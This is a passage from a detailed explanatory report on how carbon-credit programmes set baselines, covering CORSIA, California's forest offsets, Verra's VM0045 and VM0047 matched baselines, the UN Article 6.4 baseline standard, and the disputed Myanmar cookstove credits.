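Governments can sell unlabelled credits to airlines. CORSIA, a scheme run by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, requires airlines to offset some of their emissions, and Sylvera describes it as giving preferential treatment to jurisdictional REDD+. For example, projects that start crediting after 2026 must monitor and compensate for later losses for at least 40 years, but government programmes may instead show that their buffer contributions would fully cover the risk over the same period. ART says its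 analysis supports this for its own pool, and it requires governments that sell to airlines to remain in TREES for 20 years.

ICAO approved the FCPF's standard in April 2026 for CORSIA's 2024–2026 phase (FCPF, 2026). EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD* (2026) reports that HFLD credits also remain eligible for CORSIA's second phase, and encourages companies to keep buying them. An airline can therefore meet a legal obligation with credits that the ICVCM has declined to label, which reduces the commercial pressure on ART to adopt the stricter test.

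## Can observed comparison forests replace forecasts and averages?

Sellers can still choose which land to enrol even if someone else sets the reference figure. California's forest programme shows the risk. The state lets polluters meet a small part of their legal obligations with offset credits, most of them from forests. Its regulator, the California Air Resources Board, used average carbon stocks for forest types in each region of the United States as reference figures, and individual developers could not change them.

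Most of the credits went to improved forest management, which means changes such as longer intervals between harvests that keep more carbon in a forest. The baseline in these projects is an amount of carbon stored, so developers gain from a low baseline, not a high one. A developer models how much carbon the forest would hold on average over 100 years without credits. The result cannot fall below the regional average, which the board calls common practice. The project then receives a large batch of credits at the start:

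upfront credits per acre = carbon standing at the start − 100-year average in the baseline

Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, tested whether the averages suited the enrolled forests. They had enough data for 65 projects with 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of all credits in the state's offset programme. They used an algorithm to identify each project's forest type from the mix of tree species in its public documents. Then they calculated a new average from US Forest Service inventory plots of that type in the same region, and recalculated the project's credits against it. They estimated that 30.0 million credits, or 29.4%, were excess (90% interval 20.5 to 38.6 million). This is a net figure, because a minority of projects had received too few.

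The averages mattered so much because in practice they became the baselines, though the board had meant them to restrain aggressive forecasts. In 89% of the projects, the developer's modelled baseline was within 5% of common practice. One project's documents explain how its developer used an optimisation technique to get as close to the limit as possible.

### How an accurate average can still over-credit

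In the Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, the board's average for mixed conifer forest combined three zones with different climates. Suppose a developer in each zone enrols 1,000 acres of typical forest whose owner was not going to reduce its carbon.

| Zone | Carbon standing (tonnes per acre) | Regional average | Upfront credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet western zone | 150.5 | 121.8 | 28,700 |
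| Second zone | 120.6 | 121.8 | 0 |
| Third zone | 100.6 | 121.8 | 0 |

The first developer earns 28,700 credits, before deductions, because its forest is in a wetter place. The average may be accurate for the region as a whole, but projects in the other two zones earn nothing upfront, so their low stocks do not cancel the excess. Owners there also have less reason to join. Badgley and colleagues found that most of the region's projects were in the wet zone.

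In the most extreme case, a developer enrolled a New Mexico forest of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine as pinyon and juniper woodland, a category for which the rules then gave an average of zero. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits, and the researchers estimated that all of them were excess.

Developers may not have done this on purpose. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* (2021) points out that forest owners can benefit from flaws in the rules without knowing about them. The same is true of errors in VM0048's risk maps.

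In *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), the regulator (the California Air Resources Board) rejected the findings. It objected that the researchers had replaced only the common practice figure and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that developers must also consider. It added that their averages came from fewer plots and had unknown uncertainty, and that the choice of plots could bias the results. The board also cited Best (2021), a response from the Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group. Best had served on the working group that drafted the basis of the board's forest rules.

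The point about legal and financial limits is weak because such limits can only raise a baseline above the regional average, and in nearly all projects they had not. The objection about small samples is stronger for individual projects. For a Sitka spruce forest in Alaska, the estimate was 13.4% over-crediting, but the interval ran from 8.4% under-crediting to 36.7% over-crediting. Small samples don't overturn the finding for all projects combined, since even the low end of the interval for total over-crediting is 20.5 million credits.

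The total may also be too low. ProPublica notes that the researchers assumed every owner would otherwise have logged, and did not try to count credits from forests that nobody was going to cut.

### Matching plots under VM0045

For improved forest management, Verra's VM0045 replaces both the forecast and the regional average with a dynamic baseline, observed on similar land during the project. Under Verra's *Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* (2025), a developer in the United States matches each of its sample plots to plots in the Forest Service's inventory:

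1. The developer keeps inventory plots with the same broad forest type, origin (planted or natural), ecological area and class of owner (public or private) as the project plot. If fewer than 50 remain, it widens the search to a larger ecological area and then to whole states.
2. It calculates how much each remaining plot differs from the project plot, using a single measure called the Mahalanobis distance. This combines features such as stand age, tree size, the productivity of the site, slope, the stock of commercial trees, and distance to a road.
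3. It selects the ten closest plots and weights each by the inverse of its distance, so a plot at distance 1 counts twice as much as one at distance 2.
4. It checks the match across the whole project. For each feature, the difference between the project's average and the comparison average must be no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

If the project's trees average 80 years old, those in the comparison plots average 75, and the standard deviation is 20 years in both groups, the score is 5/20 = 0.25, and the match just passes. If a feature fails, the developer repeats the process with fewer than ten plots for each match. Once the match passes, the plots and weights stay fixed for the crediting period unless a plot becomes unusable.

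The credits come from the difference in growth. If the project's forest gains 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre each year and the comparison plots gain 1 tonne because some of their owners log, the project earns 2 credits per acre each year before deductions. One deduction is for leakage, since other owners may log more to meet the demand for timber. This deduction is 10% of the reduction in harvested biomass if the project does not permanently reduce the timber supply, and 20, 40 or 70% if it does.

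Owners earn no credits simply for carbon that was already in the forest. The owner in the wet western zone of the Southern Cascades would get none if the forest grew at the same rate as its matched comparison plots. The developer also cannot alter the baseline data, because a government agency measures the comparison plots for a national inventory, but the developer still measures its own plots.

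But the observations can be out of date, because the Forest Service revisits plots every five to seven years in the eastern United States and every ten in the west. The first years of a baseline therefore use changes from before the project began. In Verra's worked example, one comparison plot lost 104.6 tonnes per unit of area in the seven years before the project started. The baseline counts this as an annual loss of 14.9 tonnes in the project's first years, although the plot was growing again by then.

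### Measuring growth from space under VM0047

VM0047 covers tree planting and other ways of restoring vegetation. Repeated ground measurements are rare on such land outside the projects, so the method relies on remote sensing for the comparison. Verra's *Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation* (2025) calls the measure a stocking index, which can be any remotely sensed quantity that correlates with the carbon in above-ground vegetation, such as a greenness index from satellite images or canopy height from airborne lasers.

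The developer randomly selects at least 30 plots in the project and looks for control plots within 100 kilometres that have the same ecosystem type, land tenure class and government incentives for planting trees. The developer then matches plots by their index values at three or more dates in the ten years before the project, so that the control plots have a similar history as well as a similar starting point. The matches must pass the same quality test as in VM0045. If they fail, the developer can search further away or use fewer control plots.

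At each verification, a ratio called the performance benchmark gives the share of the growth that would have happened anyway:

performance benchmark = annual rise in the index on control plots / annual rise on project plots

If the index rises by 0.01 a year on the control plots and 0.05 on the project plots, the benchmark is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If field crews then measure 10,000 tonnes of new carbon in the project, it can claim 8,000 tonnes before other deductions.

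An index that missed half the sparse natural regrowth on the control plots would reduce the benchmark to 0.1 and raise the claim to 9,000. This 50% error in the baseline increases the credits by only 12.5%, whereas in a REDD+ project it could multiply them. Dynamic baselines are therefore easier to trust for planting on bare pasture, where little would have grown anyway, than for land where trees are already returning.

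The developer hires whoever supplies the index. Verra has vetted three data providers, Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial, but developers can use others. Verra's *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation, v1.1* (2025) requires applicants for vetting to describe how they provide data at least once a year, with pixels no larger than 30 metres, and to give evidence that their index tracks biomass. Vetting does not guarantee that Verra will accept the data for a particular project. Sylvera also rates carbon credits, so it could rate a project whose baseline depends on its own data.

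Some VM0047 projects have no comparison land. If a developer plants at most 50 scattered trees per hectare without changing how the land is used, it counts the trees and has to justify that project's baseline individually.

### The first credits and the ICVCM's conditions

Verra revised VM0045 to meet the ICVCM's criteria (Verra 2025), and the ICVCM approved the new version, 1.2, in August 2025. In December Verra issued the first 18,326 labelled credits under the method to a project for owners of small woodlands in Central Appalachia (Verra 2025). The American Forest Foundation, which developed the project, could not change the inventory data, but it had helped Verra write version 1.2, which sets the rules for using the data.

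VM0047 took longer to produce credits. It came into force in September 2023, and by June 2025 it had 105 listed projects in 40 countries, according to Verra's *Overview of VM0047 v1.1* (2025). In April 2026, Verra approved the first issuance, of 230,120 credits, for Brazil Cerrado 1, which combines native restoration with commercial forestry on degraded cattle pasture (Verra, 2026). The ICVCM has approved both versions of the method. Verra's announcements of the first credits do not include how much the comparison plots grew, so readers cannot tell from them how much the dynamic baselines reduced the claims.

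ACR, an American crediting programme, still uses modelled baselines for improved forest management but has added a later check, the *Tool for Dynamic Evaluation of Baselines* (2025), to re-examine a baseline during the crediting period. The ICVCM made this check a condition for labelling emission-reduction credits under version 2.0 of ACR's method, but not for removal credits, which represent carbon the forest has newly absorbed. The ICVCM also required a leakage deduction from projects that reduce wood production by less than 5%, which ACR had exempted.

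ACR's *Summary of Changes* (2025) makes the tool optional for projects validated under earlier versions. Developers who expect their baselines to hold up have the most reason to use it. Those with inflated baselines can skip the tool and sell their emission-reduction credits without the label.

### What matching can miss

Matched plots can look alike but have owners with different plans. VM0045 distinguishes only between public and private owners, so it can match a timber company's plot with one owned by a family that would never cut its trees.

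Suppose half of the private owners in an area log their forests and half never will. Unlogged forest gains 3 tonnes per acre a year and logged forest loses 1, so the comparison average is a gain of 1. A family that was never going to log can enrol, change nothing and earn 2 credits per acre each year. If equal numbers of both kinds of owner joined and all of them stopped logging, the total would still be correct, because the loggers would improve by 4 tonnes per acre but earn only 2 credits, which offsets the 2 unearned credits. But joining costs much less for owners who never planned to log, so they are more likely to join.

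This is the same selection problem as in California, although the average is much better. VM0045 excludes harvest-reduction projects on land where a legal restriction already limits logging, but it cannot exclude owners who prefer to keep their trees.

Researchers could test how much matching misses by applying it to plots that have never been in a carbon project, where the true effect is zero. They would match these plots with others and check whether the estimated effect is close to zero. The match-quality tests in VM0045 and VM0047 are weaker because they compare forests only up to the start of the project. VM0047's test is the better of the two because it compares ten years of past change, and forests that have changed similarly for that long are more likely to share hidden influences. VM0045 does not require a match on past growth.

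The evidence Swinfield and colleagues cite against a large hidden factor comes from tropical deforestation, so it does not rule one out in American woodlands, where an owner's intentions may matter more than anything recorded in the inventory.

Developers also have some choice in how plots are matched. Under VM0045 they can set limits on how far plots may differ, add features they can justify, and leave out elevation, which Verra's *Methodology for Improved Forest Management* has listed as optional since version 1.2. Under VM0047 they choose the index and the number of control plots. They must fix the match before most of the growth takes place, so they cannot know which choice will eventually earn the most credits. But VM0045's early baseline uses changes that the Forest Service has already measured, so a developer could compare several permitted matches and see which gives the most credits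 in the first years. To detect this, a verifier would have to ask about the matches the developer rejected.

### Which forests belong in the comparison?

The choice of comparison pool can matter more than the matching. Isometric, another crediting programme, compares projects with similar forests in the same region where commercial logging is under way. This is appropriate if the project's forest would otherwise have been logged too, and the programme requires legal and operational evidence of that. If the forest would have been left standing anyway, every comparison plot overstates the threat to it. VM0045's wider pool includes owners who don't log, so it is less prone to this error, but it may give too few credits to an owner who was about to sell the timber.

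Projects can also affect the land they are compared with. If a large project withholds timber and nearby owners log more to replace it, the comparison plots lose carbon and the project appears more successful. The leakage deduction covers part of the extra logging, but VM0045 gives priority to nearby plots, where the extra logging may be heaviest.

Both methods let developers exclude land in other carbon projects from the comparison pool. Including that land would be more conservative, because its owners may also be protecting their trees, which would raise the comparison average and reduce the credits issued. Developers therefore have a reason to exclude it, but excluding it also gives a more accurate estimate of what would happen without carbon payments.

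### Where the inventories run out

VM0045 needs permanent plots from a representative inventory, with numbered trees that surveyors remeasure at least every ten years. So far the method has worked only in the United States, where its rules cover the 48 contiguous states but not Alaska. Under California's programme, one Alaskan forest category had 79 inventory plots supporting more than 9.5 million upfront credits.

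In May 2026 Verra proposed criteria for using other countries' inventories. The proposal absorbed an earlier plan to add Finland, Norway and Sweden, which Verra's *Revision to VM0045 Methodology for Improved Forest Management* describes. Rich countries with long-established forestry statistics are likely to qualify first, while much of the over-crediting in REDD+ occurred in countries that would struggle to meet the criteria soon. Satellites can supply some of the missing data, as VM0047 shows, but selective logging in a dense forest is harder to measure by satellite than new trees on pasture.

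Finer matching also reduces the number of plots available for each comparison. Badgley and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make the estimate less certain, because similar forests vary less. But some forests may have too few comparable plots to justify any credits, and a programme must then exclude them or go back to a coarser average.

### Income that depends on the neighbours

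A developer with a fixed baseline can estimate its credits before it invests. With a dynamic baseline, its income also depends on what other landowners do. VM0045's deduction for uncertainty makes that income vary more. If the 95% confidence interval extends more than 15% either side of the estimated effect, the developer loses a percentage of its credits equal to the excess over 15%.

Suppose the interval is always 0.5 tonnes either side, and timber prices fall so far that most neighbours stop logging:

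| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Project's growth (tonnes per acre) | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison growth | 1 | 2.5 |
| Estimated effect | 2 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | 25% | 100% |
| Deduction | 10% | 85% |
| Credits per acre | 1.8 | 0.075 |

The developer has managed its forest in the same way, but its credits fall by 96%. Most of the fall is correct, because the project now prevents much less logging. Under a fixed baseline, it would have kept earning credits for preventing logging that was no longer going to happen. The rest of the fall comes from the deduction, which cuts credits most heavily when the measured effect is small.

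Lenders may be reluctant to finance a project whose income can disappear in this way, and a landowner who has given up timber sales may not be able to wait for prices to recover. California's regulator similarly said that it updated its rules only periodically because it had to balance new science against a stable framework for investment. Its fixed averages gave investors that stability, but they also let polluters who bought the excess credits emit more than the real reductions justified.

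## How does the UN's Article 6.4 Supervisory Body set baselines, and did its first credits pass the test?

A programme can also start from a developer's estimate but require a cut to it. The UN does this in the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which credits projects from landfills to cookstoves under Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its baseline standard dates from May 2025, but the first credits it approved, in February 2026, did not have to meet it.

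A Supervisory Body of 12 members, nominated by regional groups of countries, runs the Article 6.4 mechanism. It approves methodologies, registers projects, accredits verifiers and oversees the registry, according to *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), published by the UN's climate change organisation, UNFCCC. A Methodological Expert Panel prepares drafts and recommendations for the Supervisory Body, which makes the decisions. Both work under rules that the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted in Glasgow in 2021.

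The Article 6.4 mechanism replaces the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), under which projects in developing countries earned credits that rich countries could count towards their targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Developing countries had no Kyoto targets, but they do have climate targets under the Paris Agreement, so a country that authorises a credit for use abroad must add the tonne back to its own emissions accounts. This "corresponding adjustment" stops two countries from counting the same reduction.

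CDM projects can move to the new mechanism if their host country approves, and more than 165 had that approval by February 2026. COP30, the annual climate conference held in November 2025, extended the deadline for transition requests to 30 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *COP30 approves key decisions on Paris Agreement market mechanisms*.

### Three ways to set a baseline

The standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, tells the authors of methodologies what their rules must contain. For each part of a project, the author must choose one of three approaches:

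- **Best available technology.** The baseline is the emissions per unit of output of the cleanest technology that people in the area could obtain and that is economically feasible and environmentally sound. The standard suggests this approach for clean cooking, among other things.
- **Ambitious benchmark.** The author or developer ranks comparable plants or households by emissions per unit of output and averages the best of them, weighted by output. The group can include at most the best 20%.
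- **Existing actual or historical emissions.** The baseline comes from the site's own past, a control group, a model or default factors. The author may use this approach where there is little data on how similar activities perform.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any later adjustment. Suppose a country has ten cement plants of equal size. The two cleanest emit 0.60 and 0.64 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, so the benchmark is their average, 0.62. A developer's plant has always emitted 0.80, and new equipment will bring it down to 0.58. The plant's reduction is 0.22 tonnes per tonne of cement if the baseline is its own past emissions, but only 0.04 if the baseline is the benchmark.

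Authors must justify their choice, and a host country can require the best available technology approach for a sector. Where it doesn't, an author who prefers the historical approach has to argue that data on similar activities are limited. Such data will often be limited in poor countries, but the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants a higher baseline.

### The required cut

Baselines that use the best available technology or a benchmark need no cut in the first year. A historical baseline does. Let B be the unadjusted baseline, A the emissions expected from the project, and u the uncertainty, which is the distance from the central estimate down to the lower end of its 95% interval, as a fraction of the estimate. The developer makes two calculations and uses the lower result:

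uncertainty-based baseline = B × (1 − u)

minimum-cut baseline = B − 0.1 × (B − A)

Suppose a factory has a historical baseline of 100,000 tonnes a year and expects to emit 60,000 with the project. Without a cut to the baseline, it would earn 40,000 credits a year.

| | Uncertainty of 15% | Uncertainty of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based baseline | 85,000 | 98,000 |
| Minimum-cut baseline | 96,000 | 96,000 |
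| Adjusted baseline (the lower) | 85,000 | 96,000 |
| Credits, before leakage | 25,000 | 36,000 |

The minimum cut always removes a tenth of the claimed reduction. The uncertainty-based cut can remove far more because it applies to the whole baseline, and a small change in the baseline, up or down, can change the credits by a much larger percentage. In the example, a 15% cut to the baseline removes 37.5% of the credits. If the project expected to emit 90,000 tonnes instead of 60,000, the same cut would leave it with no credits.

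The cut is also larger than the deductions in the forest programmes, at about four and a half times VM0048's discount and almost four times the TREES deduction for the same normally distributed error. It must also reflect every cause of uncertainty, including measurement error and the assumptions behind the baseline.

The rule's weakness is that developers gain by reporting low uncertainty. In the example, the minimum cut applies at any uncertainty up to 4%. Above that, the factory loses 1,000 credits for each extra percentage point. A developer who could justify 4% instead of 15% would earn 44% more credits. The standard allows expert judgement in estimating uncertainty, so some of the difference may depend on whose judgement the methodology accepts. Methodology authors may also propose a different way to calculate the cut, as long as they consider the minimum.

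A cut protects buyers only from errors smaller than the cut. If the factory's true baseline was 70,000 tonnes, it deserved 10,000 credits, but with 15% uncertainty it still receives 25,000. An honestly estimated 95% interval would rarely miss the true baseline by that much. But a developer who has overstated the baseline, deliberately or not, is also likely to have overstated how certain it is.

### Tightening every year

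After the first year, the cut to the baseline must grow each year by at least 1% of the first year's baseline. A methodology can apply the increase in steps, at most three years apart. If the factory's cut grows each year by 1% of its unadjusted baseline, its adjusted baseline falls by 1,000 tonnes a year. Its credits drop from 25,000 in the first year to 21,000 in the fifth, even though its emissions stay at 60,000 tonnes a year.

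This cut applies under all three approaches. The Supervisory Body can exempt baselines that use the best available technology or a benchmark, for example if the cut would leave a project with no credits to sell, but it cannot exempt historical baselines.

The 1% is more a policy choice than an estimate. *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reports that Martin Hession, then chair of the Supervisory Body, said at UN talks in Bonn in June 2025 that the figure was thought to match the ambition of the Paris Agreement. The article also reports calls for a solid justification. The standard lists reasons to adjust baselines faster or slower, such as an industry's established plan for cutting emissions or the cost of a new technology, but shows no calculation behind the minimum.

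Hession also described the starting point for historical emissions as 10% lower, which is easy to misread because the 10% applies to the claimed reduction. In the example with 2% uncertainty, the baseline starts only 4% lower.

A fixed 1% is too little if emissions would have fallen faster without the project. If cheaper equipment would have cut the factory's emissions by 3% a year, the annual increase covers only a third of the decline. The standard therefore requires methodologies to account for any trend with a material effect, and adds a separate check.

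### The business-as-usual check

For this check, participants also estimate business-as-usual (BAU) emissions, the most plausible course of emissions without the project. If several scenarios are plausible, they must use the most conservative. They must include policies already in force or due to start during the crediting period, and assume that people obey the law. They then reduce the BAU estimate with the same two formulas to get a "conservative" version.

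The adjusted baseline must be lower than the conservative business-as-usual (BAU) estimate. If it isn't when the project is being planned, the developer has to lower it further. Participants repeat the comparison for each calendar year in their monitoring reports, and the lower of the two figures becomes that year's baseline.

Suppose that in the factory's third year a new efficiency law would have reduced its emissions to 90,000 tonnes anyway. With 15% uncertainty, the conservative BAU estimate is 76,500. The adjusted baseline, after two annual increases in the cut, is 83,000. The factory must use the lower figure, so it earns 16,500 credits instead of 23,000.

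Participants can update at least part of an Article 6.4 baseline to reflect events, which is an improvement on a baseline that stays fixed for years, such as VM0048's. The methodology specifies which inputs they update and which stay fixed for the whole crediting period.

However, participants may produce both estimates, often from the same records, so comparing them is much less likely to reveal bad data than to reveal changes in law or technology. If a factory has exaggerated how much fuel it used to burn, its historical baseline and its business-as-usual estimate will both be too high, and so will the lower of the two.

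### Who may supply the numbers

The standard permits four kinds of organisation to set a baseline or the values used to calculate one:

| Who | What it may set |
|---|---|
| Supervisory Body | The best available technology, for the whole world or a smaller area |
| Host country | The best available technology within its borders, and standardised values such as the emissions from a unit of grid electricity |
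| Methodology author | A baseline scenario or values for some or all of the projects that use the methodology, valid for a limited time |
| Project participants | Their own baseline, by following a procedure in the methodology |

The standard encourages methodology authors to use common values, to avoid "the risk of selection bias in using project-specific approaches". Such bias can push baselines too high, as it did when developers of forest projects chose among permitted methods. Even an imperfect common value removes that choice.

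But the standard only encourages standardisation. A methodology can still leave the calculation to participants and let them use their own internal data where that is the most appropriate source. Like the ICVCM's Assessment Framework, the standard recognises the developer's conflict of interest but does not require someone else to supply the estimate.

Host countries have mixed incentives. A generous default attracts investors, but a country that authorises credits for use abroad must add every credited tonne back to its own emissions accounts, even if the reduction never happened. If a buyer uses 100 authorised credits from a project that cut emissions by only 15 tonnes, the host country must cut another 85 tonnes elsewhere or fall short of its target. This should make governments more careful than participants in voluntary markets, although the shortfall may not appear until years after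 the investment, when different ministers are in office.

The experts who draft the rules may have conflicts of interest. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM22 on conflict of interest* (2026) argues that Methodological Expert Panel members should declare a conflict when they have a strong financial interest in the outcome, even if they had no part in the methodology under discussion. The campaign group gives the baseline standard as an example, because it affects the approval of many methodologies at once. The group doubts that the Supervisory Body and the UN secretariat monitor such conflicts properly.

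In May 2026 the Supervisory Body asked the secretariat for a paper on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and the selection of experts, and decided against more live-streaming of panel meetings for now (UNFCCC, *Twenty-first meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body*, 2026). It discussed the paper in July and asked for a revised version, which it will consider at a meeting in 2027 (UNFCCC, *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body*, 2026).

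### The first credits

The first issuance went to PoA 10471, which distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. A programme of activities, or PoA, is a group of similar small projects under one coordinator, in this case the Climate Change Center, a South Korean non-profit. The credits cover January 2021 to May 2022. Myanmar has authorised some of them for Korean companies to use in South Korea's emissions trading system, and these also count towards South Korea's climate target. Myanmar keeps the rest for its own target.

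The UN announced the approval on 26 February 2026 and said the number of credits was about 40% lower than under the CDM. The chair of the Supervisory Body, Mkhuthazi Steleki, said the result "ensures that each credited tonne genuinely represents a tonne reduced".

Carbon Market Watch's *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* disputes this. It calculates that the programme would have received 1.1 million credits under the old CDM rules and receives just under 650,000 under the new ones, but that its likely effect on the climate justified only about 90,000. On these figures, the programme would have received about 12 times as many credits as were justified under the old rules, and it still receives about seven times as many.

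These claims are compatible, because the UN compared the credits with the old rules and Carbon Market Watch compared them with an estimate of the real reduction. A 40% cut doesn't show whether the remaining 60% is sound, so Steleki's statement that every tonne is genuine needs evidence about what happened in people's kitchens.

To see where a sevenfold gap could come from, it helps to look at how cookstove credits work. In simplified form:

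credits = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × non-renewable fraction × emissions per tonne of wood − leakage

Most of these terms multiply each other, so moderate errors compound. If three of them are each 1.9 times too high, the number of credits is almost seven times too high.

### The value that changed

Nearly all of the 40% cut came from one input, the fraction of non-renewable biomass (the share of the saved wood that would not have grown back). The programme's new value for it was roughly 40% lower than the old one.

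The programme had to use the lower value. Carbon Market Watch reported in April 2025 that another CDM cookstove programme, PoA 10415, then first in line to transfer, was on course to receive 26 times more credits than its likely effect justified. At the time, the rules encouraged transferring projects to update the fraction but did not require it. The Supervisory Body then made the update compulsory, along with a reassessment of leakage. EnviroNews Nigeria reported this decision in May 2025, alongside the adoption of the baseline standard.

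The Supervisory Body went further in May 2026 and adopted a tool that includes default values for the fraction. It also asked the expert panel to add more countries and update the uncertainty estimates within three years. As with the ICVCM's cookstove conditions, a rule-setter took control of a number that had been inflated, but the programme's other numbers did not change.

### The stoves nobody monitored

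According to Carbon Market Watch, the largest remaining problem is that many families keep using their old stoves alongside the new one, which researchers call stacking. Suppose a household used to burn 4 tonnes of wood a year, and the new stove needs half as much for the same meals. If the family does all its cooking on the new stove, it saves 2 tonnes. If it does only 40% of its cooking there, it burns 0.8 tonnes in the new stove and 2.4 in the old one, and saves 0.8. A calculation that ignores the old stove still credits the household with saving 2 tonnes, two and a half times the real figure.

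Carbon Market Watch writes that a stacking rate of 68% is conservative according to scientific literature, but that neither the programme's documents nor its methodology accounts for stacking. The methodology, AMS-II.G, doesn't require a meter on the stove. Carbon Market Watch cites a 2024 peer-reviewed study that linked AMS-II.G to more over-crediting than any other cookstove method. The ICVCM has refused to label credits issued under AMS-II.G.

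Stacking alone probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if the 68% were the share of all cooking done on other stoves, removing it would reduce 650,000 credits to about 208,000, still more than twice Carbon Market Watch's estimate. The rest would have to come from other inputs, which Carbon Market Watch lists as how much fuel people used before the programme, how many adopted the stove, how often they used it, and the conversion between charcoal and firewood. People may also use a new stove more while somebody is observing them, which would inflate survey results.

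Carbon Market Watch's figure of 90,000 also has weaknesses. The group campaigns against weak credits, and it relies on values from scientific literature that may not fit these households in Myanmar. But even if the programme reduced emissions by three times as much as the group estimates, it received about 2.4 times as many credits as it should have. Substantial over-crediting therefore seems likely, though the exact factor of seven is uncertain.

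Carbon Market Watch also questions whether the credits are additional, because they cover cooking done up to five years before the approval. The UN defends the transfer as recognition of earlier investment. That may be fair to investors who expected CDM credits, and refusing the transfer could discourage others from investing early. But approval in 2026 cannot have caused a family to burn less wood in 2021. Any effect could at most have come from the expectation of some kind of credit.

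### Why the new standard did not apply

The baseline standard covers new methodologies written for the Paris mechanism. PoA 10471, the Myanmar programme, used an old CDM methodology, which the Glasgow rules allowed transferring projects to keep for a limited period. The 2025 version of the standard also applied only to individual projects, not to programmes of activities. The programme was therefore not subject to the required cut, the annual tightening or the BAU check. It had to meet a separate transition standard, which the Supervisory Body has revised repeatedly since 2023.

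The first issuance therefore tested the transition rules and provides little evidence of how well the baseline standard works. Later issuances may resemble it, because the 165 or more projects in the queue are also CDM projects. COP30 asked the Supervisory Body to prioritize reviewing the CDM methodologies that such projects use.

Applying the standard's minimum cut to the Myanmar programme would have removed only a tenth of the claimed reduction. That would still have left about 585,000 credits, six and a half times Carbon Market Watch's estimate. A wide uncertainty interval could have led to a much larger cut. But the over-crediting from stacking comes partly from miscounting what people burn during the programme, and a lower baseline does not correct that count. A different approach to setting the baseline might have made more difference, since a baseline set by the best available cooking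 technology could be much lower than one based on an open fire.

New methodologies are arriving slowly. UNFCCC's *Meetings of the Supervisory Body* lists the first, for landfill gas, in October 2025. Methodologies for nitric acid plants and renewable electricity followed in May and July 2026. In July the Supervisory Body also returned a draft for efficient household stoves to the expert panel with questions.

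One of the Supervisory Body's questions was whether the benchmark should use the median of the best performers instead of their average when data are heavily skewed. If the five best households emit 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 tonnes a year, their average is 0.84 and their median is 1.0. A project household that emits 0.6 tonnes would then generate 0.40 credits under the median and 0.24 under the average. The median is less sensitive to one unusual household, but here it also gives the developer two thirds more credits.

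At its meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026, the Supervisory Body approved the stove methodology, a methodology for switching to cleaner cooking energy, and a new version of the transition standard, according to UNFCCC's *23rd meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026).

The Supervisory Body also approved version 2 of the baseline standard. The July draft by the UNFCCC's expert panel, also titled *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, extended the rules to programmes of activities. A methodology could make each project in a programme establish its own baseline scenario, have one set for the whole programme, or specify the scenario itself. The draft kept the formulas for the required cut and the 1% minimum. These may still change, because in July the Supervisory Body asked the panel for a future revision that includes the "relative" downward adjustment used in the renewable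 electricity methodology.

### Objections to the Myanmar programme

The programme has also drawn objections on human-rights grounds. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, one month into the period the credits cover. For the other 16 months, military-controlled authorities were responsible for carrying out and monitoring the programme, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026). The junta has very likely benefited financially, according to the letter, although nobody has published the financial arrangements. Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026) had announced a report on these links in June, written with the Myanmar Policy Institute, the South Korean group Plan 1.5 and others.

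The conflict also makes the numbers less reliable. People who flee their homes may leave their stoves behind, yet the letter says the monitoring documents did not acknowledge the changed conditions. The verifier, like others accredited by the UN, works under contract to project participants. It could not visit because of the danger, so it relied on 22 online interviews, two of them with women, for a programme that had distributed nearly a million stoves.

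The 22 interviews would have been too few to establish how often people used the stoves, even if all had been with randomly chosen stove users. If half of those interviewed said they had stopped using an old stove, the 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. A verifier can use a few interviews to check whether a developer's larger survey looks credible, but this is weak evidence in a country at war, where people may be afraid to speak freely.

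More than 130 organisations have called for the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits and order an independent investigation (Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026)). They published their letter on 6 October, during the Supervisory Body's meeting in Bonn. As of early December, the Supervisory Body does not appear to have replied publicly. In July it had agreed to answer a letter from stakeholders, but its meeting report does not identify the letter or its subject. Only the participants, the host country and people directly affected by the programme could appeal, and they had 14 days to do so after the approval in February.

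If the Supervisory Body accepted the objections, it would have no established way to remove the programme from the mechanism. In May 2026 it saw merit in creating a process for deregistering projects, but concluded that it needed a mandate from the parties to the Paris Agreement. It decided to ask for one in a future annual report.

*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that COP31 in Antalya ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, though countries adopted decisions on several individual subjects. No published COP31 decision appears to give the Supervisory Body this power or change its baseline rules.

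## Who pays the estimators and verifiers, and does that change what they report?

Participants in the Myanmar stove programme hired the company that checked it. This is still the normal arrangement in carbon markets, including under Article 6.4. Under VM0048, however, developers no longer hire the estimators who forecast deforestation. A randomised trial in India suggests that such changes can make reports much more accurate, although it tested pollution readings rather than forecasts.

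### How Verra pays its mappers

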